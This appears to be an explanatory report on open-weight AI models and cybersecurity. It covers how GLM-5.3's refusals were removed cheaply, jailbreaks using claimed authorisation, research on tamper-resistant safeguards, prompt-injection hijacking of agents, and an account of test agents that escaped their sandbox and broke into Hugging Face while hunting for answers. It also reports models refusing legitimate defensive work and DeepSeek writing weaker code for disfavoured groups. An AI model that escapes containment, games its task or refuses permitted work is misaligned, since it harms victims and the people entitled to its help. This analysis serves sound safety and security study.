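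The government tests also compared open-weight models with closed ones that most attackers can't use. CAISI and AISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. If Z.ai's figure is right, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well above what CAISI measured for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 even without safeguards. Someone without access to Mythos may therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a closed model that is better at hacking but blocks their requests.

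## Whether safeguards last once the weights are public

GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack critical systems. In Anthropic's tests, it refused more than 90% of plainly harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers then altered a copy of the model, using computing that cost about $4,400, and the altered copy refused between 2% and 12%. According to Kumari, several other developers released altered versions within days of the model's launch.

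Few people in the dispute deny that users can remove a model's refusals once its weights are public. The open questions are how much protection the refusals gave and whether developers can build in safeguards that last longer.

### Why a refusal comes off and a classifier does not

A model first learns to program from a huge amount of text. Late in training, the developer teaches it to refuse by adding examples of declining harmful requests. These examples affect when the model uses its knowledge but don't remove that knowledge. People who download the weights get both the knowledge and the refusals, and because training produced the refusals, more training can undo them.

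Refusal is also a small part of what a model has learned. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models depended on a single pattern of internal activity. Suppressing that pattern mostly stopped the models from refusing and left nearly all their other abilities intact. This helps explain why abliteration takes little computing power and does little damage to the model.

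Users have no copy of a classifier that runs on a company's server, so they can only try to word requests that get past it. Some succeed, but the company can study what they did and update the classifier. With a published model, an attacker can experiment in private for as long as they like, and the developer can't update the attacker's copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* makes this comparison after describing hundreds of ways that testers found around the safeguards of two closed models.

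The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, and only the training is in the weights that people download.

Developers can also publish a classifier. In 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, which checks text and images against rules written in plain language. It could help a business that offers an open-weight model to its customers and doesn't want them writing malware with it, but an attacker running their own copy of the model can leave the classifier out.

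### What it cost to remove GLM-5.3's refusals

Anthropic's alteration took about 2,200 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) at roughly $2 each. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate, from a footnote, that a team that had done it before would need closer to 600 hours, or about $1,200.

Anyone who can afford to run GLM-5.3 privately for a couple of weeks can also afford to remove its refusals. At the same hourly price, the eight-chip server that Saxe described would cost $16 an hour, so $4,400 would rent it for about eleven days. People who download a copy that someone else has altered don't have to pay for the alteration.

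Anthropic used three public sets of harmful requests to measure how often an altered version of GLM-5.3 refused. ITmedia's Japanese report, *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, gives refusal rates of about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. Tom's Hardware gives a single rate of 6%, about the average of the three, and 14% for an altered version of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

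The altered model did as well as the original on science questions, and its hacking scores fell by only a few per cent in some tests. Kumari describes a screenshot in which the model still identified the risks of a harmful instruction but followed it anyway.

The researchers also tried to get GLM-5.3 to help with simulated attacks, making 50 attempts with each of three methods. The unaltered model helped 64% of the time when they told it that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time when they interfered with its written reasoning. The altered copy helped every time. Because the samples were small, the true rate for the first method could be anywhere from about half to three quarters.

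Z.ai says it spent two weeks strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards before publishing the weights, while Anthropic says Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk thinks both statements can be true, because any safeguards Z.ai added to the weights could be removed. But the cover story, which requires no access to the weights, worked on the unaltered model nearly two times in three, so the model's refusals were weak even before anyone removed them.

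The cover story failed against Claude, but Fasano and colleagues tested "safeguarded" Claude models, so classifiers may have blocked some of the requests. The result therefore does not show how much better Anthropic is at training a model to refuse.

### How often open-weight models refuse as released

Results for unaltered models seem to conflict because testers asked for different things. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 its 30 openly malicious requests with and without jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. Even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, the model fully complied with only a small share of the requests. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who used one to get past a refusal might have received little useful help.

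SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, reached a seemingly opposite result. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks SaferAI gave it, and none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

The two findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like those in most hacking benchmarks, had no stated criminal purpose. That would fit CAISI's results, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-building tasks. Three months later, GLM-5.3 also refused nothing in Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security.

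AISI also found its tests of open-weight models "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Even if a model refused 90% of the time, ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt were independent. A company hosting the model might notice a customer doing this, but nobody monitors a copy that someone runs privately.

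| Model | Request or task | Tester | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious requests | CAISI | Most |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-building tasks | CAISI | None |
| GLM-5.2 | Offensive hacking and dual-use biology | SaferAI | None |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | AISI | Occasional |
| GLM-5.3 | 13 attack scenarios | Irregular | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Harmful requests | Anthropic | Over 90% |
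| GLM-5.3, altered | Harmful requests | Anthropic | 2% to 12% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, altered | Harmful requests | Anthropic | 14% |

Given these results, abliteration matters less for hacking than the drop in refusals from over 90% to a few per cent suggests. An attacker who wants an exploit for a browser flaw can leave out the reason and get help from the model as Z.ai released it. Removing refusals matters more when the request itself makes the purpose obvious, such as an order to encrypt a hospital's files and write the ransom note. Abliteration also makes the model more dependable for a long attack, where a refusal halfway through could waste the earlier work.

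### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker can't unlock knowledge that a model never learned. The best evidence that leaving out dangerous knowledge can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models kept their other abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This protection was more than ten times as durable as the safeguards that developers add after the main training.

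These models had 6.9 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3. They could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker who has the right documents, or gives the model a search tool, can get around some of the filtering.

Filtering is harder for hacking because the skill overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Few people who use a model at work need to know how to make a virus more contagious, but programmers and people building exploits both need a model that understands how software uses memory and why certain mistakes cause crashes. Descriptions of past vulnerabilities also teach a model how to avoid and repair them. Removing all this material might make a model worse at writing secure code as well as at hacking.

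GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so both learned from the same original body of text. GLM-5.2 failed every task in Anthropic's internal exploit-building test, while GLM-5.3 completed four of 100. The difference came from later training, so filtering the original text would have prevented it only if the filter had removed something that the later training depended on.

Z.ai describes the model's new hacking skill as "emergent". In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company reports the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation. But Axios reported that Z.ai also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, so the skill was not purely a side effect of learning to code. A developer that wanted a less dangerous model could leave out this practice. It is unclear how much of the skill would remain, because Z.ai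 has not published a version trained without it.

The UK institute has raised a similar possibility about a closed model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute warned hacking ability could improve quickly if it is a by-product of better reasoning, coding and autonomy. Developers are competing to improve all three, and a filter that worked on one model might do less for the next.

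Someone with the weights could also give the model the hacking practice it lacks. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit works, so a model can learn from thousands of attempts, even without written instructions. A model can't test a biological weapon this way, so missing knowledge in biology is much harder to replace.

### Training that resists tampering

Other researchers have tried to make the weights themselves hard to alter. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model, then adjusts the weights so that the retraining fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that models trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining.

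Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) later found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat such protections. This is a serious weakness because an attacker can keep trying different kinds of retraining until one works, so the developer has to anticipate them all.

A related method, machine unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that further training could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison with the 10,000 steps that the filtered models withstood, but the large gap suggests that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it.

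Petropoulos and colleagues note two common criticisms of these techniques, that they weaken useful abilities and that people can get around them. They still think it is far too early to give up on the research and want companies that publish weights to invest more in it.

A safeguard could be useful even if it can be broken. Suppose one made removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost a hundred times as much, or about $440,000. A government could easily pay that but would have little reason to share the result. Hobbyists would probably give up. Ordinary criminals might have to wait until someone found a cheaper method, which could give defenders weeks or months. But the protection would end as soon as anyone posted an altered copy.

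Even a perfect defence against tampering would not have stopped GLM-5.3 from helping in Irregular's scenarios, because the unmodified model did not refuse those tasks. For such a defence to help, the developer would also have to decide which hacking tasks the model should refuse, and nobody, including a legitimate security team, could change that decision afterwards.

### Testing the most dangerous version before release

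A developer can assume that safeguards will fail and measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, they had it practise capture-the-flag challenges using programming tools.

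The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. By the time Petropoulos and colleagues wrote about the release, hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss were available, the outcome assumed in the test.

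OpenAI's study went further than the 2026 tests of Chinese models. CAISI tested only an unaltered copy of GLM-5.2, with its built-in refusals in place, so it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals but, as far as its published results show, did not train the model to hack better.

Removing refusals lets an attacker use the skill a model already has, while further training can add new skill. Adding skill is much harder, but Z.ai did it in two months to turn GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. Anyone running a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June would have had to match that training effort to find out how dangerous its weights could become.

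A tester could reasonably assume an attacker with fewer resources than Z.ai. But training methods improve and computing gets cheaper, so a model that passed a worst-case test in 2025 might fail the same test with 2027 methods, and by then nobody could withdraw the published weights. A developer could allow for this by not publishing a model that only narrowly passes.

### What weak refusals still stop

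Most people who use an open-weight model never alter it. Because GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, many of its users send requests to a company that hosts it. If someone with no hacking experience asks such a service to break into a former employer's network, the unaltered model will probably decline. Some people might rephrase the request, but others will give up, especially if the service can identify them.

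But an attacker does not need much skill to do better. Claiming to have permission worked most of the time in Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, and the hacker in Uren's example got help from two closed models the same way. Someone who can rent a server can download one of the altered copies. Vonk notes that the people who post these copies answer to no one, and that getting this level of hacking ability used to require going through a vetting programme but now requires "a rental bill".

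Refusals probably deter impulsive people more than determined ones. That is somewhat useful, because impulsive people can cause serious damage with a capable model. Refusals help most when the model is too large for these people to run themselves, and they help less as smaller models such as GLM-5.3-Flash improve, because those are cheaper to run privately.

Built-in refusals also help businesses that mean no harm. A company that builds a customer service chatbot on an open-weight model doesn't want customers to use it to write malware. ITmedia points out that businesses running their own models have to maintain safeguards that a cloud service might otherwise provide. Refusals give these businesses basic protection from the start, and they have no reason to remove it.

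On this evidence, regulators have little reason to treat refusals as protection against professional attackers. A developer that wants to reduce the risk from such attackers has to limit what the model can do or delay publishing its weights. Better refusals would mostly affect people who use the model as released, including defenders who ask for the same exploits as attackers.

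## What refusals and filters cost defenders

Refusals and classifiers block some requests from people protecting their own systems. The best-known example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when the company's security staff had to switch from American closed models to a Chinese open-weight one.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it never planned to release, could build exploits. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual classifiers to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a server that supplied software packages. On 8 July the agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's later technical report.

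The agents were looking for the test's answers and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. They then uploaded datasets designed to make the company's servers reveal secrets and run commands when processing the data. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the systems that run the live service.

Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion but underrated its seriousness and did not alert the on-call staff, which delayed the response, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). Once involved, staff closed the flaws, removed the intruder and replaced the affected credentials.

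Hugging Face's staff also had to work out what the intruder had done. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, in which real damage was mixed with decoy activity. Staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and identify every credential the intruder had touched, which meant sending a model large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. They tried commercial models first, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, the company wrote, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and says they refused a large part of the work.

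The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers. ZenML reports that the model helped them work out how the intruder had disguised stolen data and recover the key. This revealed about four times as many stolen secrets as they had first found. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of days, and that no attack data or credentials left its systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and then gave the company vetted access to OpenAI's models.

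The case shows that safeguards can block urgent and clearly legitimate work, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to do that work instead. It does not show that the refusals worsened the damage. The known delay came from the failed alert, and Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to refusals or whether it had applied for vetted access. Anthropic's programme, which began in April, could have reduced the blocks on Opus, but it did not cover Fable.

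A single case also can't show how often this happens. Few victims could run a very large model at short notice, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Delangue drew the broad lesson that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face is more cautious in its written account, saying the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

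David Sacks went further than Delangue, arguing that American models should not be limited on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. But two American models with reduced safeguards carried out the break-in, so supporters of safeguards can cite it as well.

### Refusals outside an emergency

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, had a similar experience during a routine security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent his team had just released. The programming tool OpenAI Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped out possible attacks and then refused to continue. Another tool, Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to switch to a less capable model. The team completed the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng writes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find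 flaws in their own code.

Refusing could have some benefit, because OpenWorker's code is public and an attacker could download it and ask for the same review. Neither AI company could tell from the request that Ng's team had written the software. Ng's stronger point is that attackers already have agents that will search the code, so a refusal may only stop the owners from finding the flaws first. He does not say what the open-weight models found, so it is hard to judge how much the refusals would have hurt his team without an alternative. He also has an interest in promoting OpenWorker, which his team used to run the two models.

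Anthropic said in October that anyone could use its generally available models to find vulnerabilities in their own source code. Ng's experience with Fable 5 suggests that the model's classifiers had not reliably allowed this in the summer. In August the company began offering a partial solution, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws and suggested patches. They can't give the model other instructions, which makes it much harder to ask for an exploit. This would suit a team with Ng's problem, but not one with Hugging Face's, because investigators have to ask new questions as they learn more.

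Refusals also hinder outside testers such as SaferAI, which could not finish its hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7. That test used offensive tasks, so it is weak evidence of how the model responds to defenders. But without special access, an independent group can't measure what such a model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often models refuse defenders' requests. They examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

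Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (changing settings to make a machine harder to attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 18.9% about incident response and none about reading logs. Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack code, which may explain why its case seems to conflict with the last figure.

Refusals were also more common when a prompt contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload" (30.5%, compared with 11.2% for other prompts), but single words do not explain most of the pattern. Campbell and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which prompts the models would refuse. Given one refused prompt and one answered prompt, a program that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning picked out the refused one about 83% of the time. A program that used only the suspicious words and any claims of permission was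 right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models seem to refuse requests whose overall meaning resembles that of a harmful request, and a question about how an attack works is bound to resemble one.

Students who said they had permission, for instance by saying they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). People may be more likely to mention permission when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers also removed these statements from refused prompts and tried again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may come from asking twice, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

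Prompts with both a suspicious word and a claim of permission had a refusal rate of 50%. This is the study's most striking figure but also its weakest, because the published percentages imply that it rests on only about ten prompts, out of about 120 that contained a suspicious word.

All three models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, so we can't infer from the rates how often models in late 2026 refuse defenders. Newer models may also respond differently to claims of permission, which worked for the hacker in Uren's example. More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, and Ng says several security officers have complained to him.

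A refusal does little harm to a person who can reword the question. Campbell and colleagues point out that it may do more harm when the defender is an AI agent. If a model refuses one step of an automated response, the agent might leave a machine exposed and still report that the job is done.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be legitimate. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. If its filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the rest, it blocks 950 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones.

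| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
| Allowed | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flagged requests, or about 2%, are malicious. In general, if a share π of requests is malicious and the filter flags a share s of those and a share f of the others, the malicious share of flagged requests is

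πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Reducing wrong flags from 5% to 1% would help a lot, but about 91% of the flagged requests would still be legitimate.

The filter blocks about 53 legitimate requests for each malicious one, but it is still worthwhile if stopping a malicious request prevents more than 53 times the harm of blocking a legitimate one. If a wrong block wastes $10 of someone's time, the filter has to prevent about $530 of damage for each malicious request it stops. A single break-in can cost far more than that. But the filter prevents much less damage if the attacker can switch to an open-weight model, and a wrong block costs much more than $10 if it delays the response to an attack.

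Context can improve these numbers. Suppose the company runs a second check on flagged requests, using the account's history and any proof that the user controls the code or website in question. If this check upholds the flag on 90% of the malicious requests and only 2% of the legitimate ones, the company blocks 855 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones. It blocks 98% fewer legitimate requests than before, and 46% of the requests it blocks are malicious. But 145 malicious requests get through instead of 50.

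A real second check would probably do worse, because two checks often misjudge the same requests. The company could also consider what the answer would be used for. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing five factors: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how harmful that attack could be, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex the request is. Several of these would favor answering Hugging Face's request. Decoding data that an intruder has already stolen contributes little to a new attack, and investigators often need to do it.

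But an attacker can fake some of this context, for example by passing off a target's code as their own or pasting in a log to make a request look like an investigation. A verified identity is harder to fake, so AI companies have increasingly relied on vetted access. The number of legitimate requests blocked is a reason to relax the filter for vetted users. If only one in 100,000 of their requests were malicious, the same filter would block more than 5,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

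### Who gets vetted access

OpenAI began vetting security professionals in February 2026. It admitted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". In August it divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models, and Daybreak Red adds specialised hacking models for vetted organisations.

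Anthropic's programme has three tiers, whose rules Anthropic set out as follows in early December:

| Tier | Permitted work includes | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
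| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The wait for the lowest tier has shortened since October, when Anthropic aimed to reply within seven business days. AppSec Santa describes a single case in which the wait was even shorter. Claude blocked a researcher one morning, and Anthropic approved them the same afternoon.

The application is harder for penetration testers. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and recent evidence of its work. Someone who has just started a one-person firm can't meet these conditions, however skilled they are.

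OpenAI also reserves its higher tier for organisations. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue, so an independent researcher with Blue access gets fewer refusals only on older models. Individual applicants also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and the programme is not available in every region. OpenAI says customer support can't override the decision if an applicant remains ineligible.

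Anthropic considers the country an applicant operates in, including the risk that a government could force the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are understandable, but acting on them excludes some people who defend systems that attackers want to break into.

Approved users can lose access by mistake. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error, then apologised and asked them to reapply. One user had been approved for more than a month before being found ineligible, according to the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*. Both companies also warn that approved users will still see some refusals.

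Some of the companies' newer commitments are meant to reduce what defenders pay. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, and Anthropic is giving $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software. These could help a water utility that can't afford the tools, but not a researcher in a country where the programme isn't available.

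Security firms also depend on AI companies' decisions about access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes security firms scrambling in June for access to the best models. A firm that a developer turns down may have to compete against rivals with better tools.

### Enrolling after an attack has begun

An organisation can apply for access while it is under attack, but approval may come too late to help with the first response. The intruder was active against Hugging Face for about four and a half days, and the serious damage began on a Saturday. If the company had applied that day under Anthropic's current rules, and Anthropic had met its two-day target, the answer would have come on Monday 13 July, the day the intrusion ended. If approved, the company could still have used the model to analyse the logs.

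After approval, an administrator still has to switch the access on for most business accounts, and companies that use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. Staff also have to complete the application when they may be busy replacing stolen passwords. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme within days, but OpenAI's own models had caused the break-in, and most victims can't expect that treatment.

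Vetted access also doesn't remove the concern about sending data outside the company. Anthropic keeps records of vetted use by default, and Hugging Face's logs contained working credentials. Some organisations have an exemption, but a company would need to arrange one beforehand.

A victim could instead hire a security firm that already has access. Anthropic lets approved firms use its models on a customer's behalf, and OpenAI has a similar scheme, described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Hiring such a firm avoids the wait for vetting, and its staff already know how to use the models. The victim still needs a contract and has to let outsiders see its data.

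Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the break-in for security executives, advises organisations to test an open-weight model before they need one. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he writes for SANS, a security training organisation. Hugging Face gives the same advice. This advice suits companies with the staff and hardware to run one. They could also enrol in a vetted programme and use whichever model is better for the job. A small hospital would probably do better to sign a contract with an enrolled security firm before anything goes wrong.

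## How political censorship in a model affects security

When American models refused to help, Hugging Face and Andrew Ng's team turned to Chinese open-weight models, whose developers must follow Chinese content rules. Developers in other countries also build on such models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out, is based on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen.

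Political censorship in a model becomes a security problem if it makes the model write worse code or refuse to help some people protect themselves, but not if the model only refuses to discuss a subject like Tiananmen Square. There is some evidence of both problems in one DeepSeek model from 2025.

### How censorship enters a model

China's 2023 rules for public AI services forbid content that could "incite the splitting of the country" and require the services to "adhere to the core socialist values" (Ko, 2026, *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*). A developer can comply by training the model to avoid or slant certain answers, by filtering what its own service shows users, or by doing both. People who download the weights get the effects of the training but not the filter.

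*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of censorship. The researchers collected 10,030 questions that DeepSeek-R1 censored even as a downloaded model, after discarding any that American models treated as harmful. R1 refused about 3% of them outright and answered the rest with stock statements favourable to China. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused 13 of the same questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but its official web chatbot was much stricter. The researchers chose the questions by R1's behaviour, so they may have missed subjects that QwQ avoids.

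A model can also pick up a slant from ordinary training text. Ko asked a model from the US company Nvidia whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when the question was written in the simplified characters used in mainland China, and 0.06 when it was written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. Nvidia had also trained the model on some data generated by Chinese models, so the web text may not be the only cause.

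### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The main evidence that censorship can weaken security is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Researchers at the security company wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. In the standing instructions that a model reads before a user's request, they said who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks.

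The researchers tried 121 combinations of details, including one with no details, and gave the model each task five times per combination, for a total of 30,250 answers. They ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results. Another language model scored the security of each answer. A person also scored 85 of the answers, and compared with those scores, the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

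Without any added details, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure:

(27.2 − 19) / 19 ≈ 43%.

In absolute terms, about eight more answers in every hundred were vulnerable.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes R1 worked out a detailed plan in its written reasoning and then refused. In a follow-up test, it built a website for a Uyghur group without a working login check, so anyone could open the administration page. The website it built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

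The Tibet result is weaker than it looks. It rests on 250 answers, from 50 tasks tried five times each. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, and all the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance could produce three or four such differences. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code. That would be better evidence if it holds across many combinations, but CrowdStrike publishes the rate for only one of them.

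That comparison also changes both the type of system and its location, and code for an industrial control system may be harder to get right wherever the system is. A fairer comparison would be with an industrial control system in the United States. CrowdStrike lists the United States among its locations, but its account doesn't include a rate for a control system there.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that worse code was a side effect. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training causes bad behaviour in unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to confirm this explanation.

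Results from a smaller model complicate the idea that political training makes code less secure. CrowdStrike found that a version with 70 billion weights, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases than R1. That is odd if political training is the cause, because Naseh and colleagues found that this version censored only 0.15% of their questions. However, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found political refusals in the same model with a program that searches for topics a model won't discuss, so it may have absorbed more censorship than the direct questions revealed.

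An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), classes the experiment as an AI incident, although it describes only harm that could occur if someone used the code. Tibetan and Uyghur groups would have the most to fear, since hackers linked to the Chinese state have targeted them for years. For most other users, the 19% baseline matters more, and it is already high enough that someone has to review the code. If a program contained ten pieces of R1's code and flaws occurred independently, the chance of at least one vulnerable piece would be about 88% at the baseline rate and 96% at the Tibet rate.

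### Political content and agent hijacking

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested Chinese models for political content and for resistance to hijacking. These properties are unrelated, though public discussion often conflates them. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

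Two months later, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers agreed, on average, with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, reports no test of political content, and CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 includes none.

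An AI agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in the emails, web pages or files it reads while working for a user. In the 2025 tests, agents using R1-0528, the DeepSeek model that resisted hijacking best, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading US models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

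GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used software that generates new attacks and keeps trying them. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide instructions.

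| Model | Agreement with party talking points | Agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (older questions) | Less resistant than R1-0528 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Similar to Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese | 12 times as likely as leading US models |
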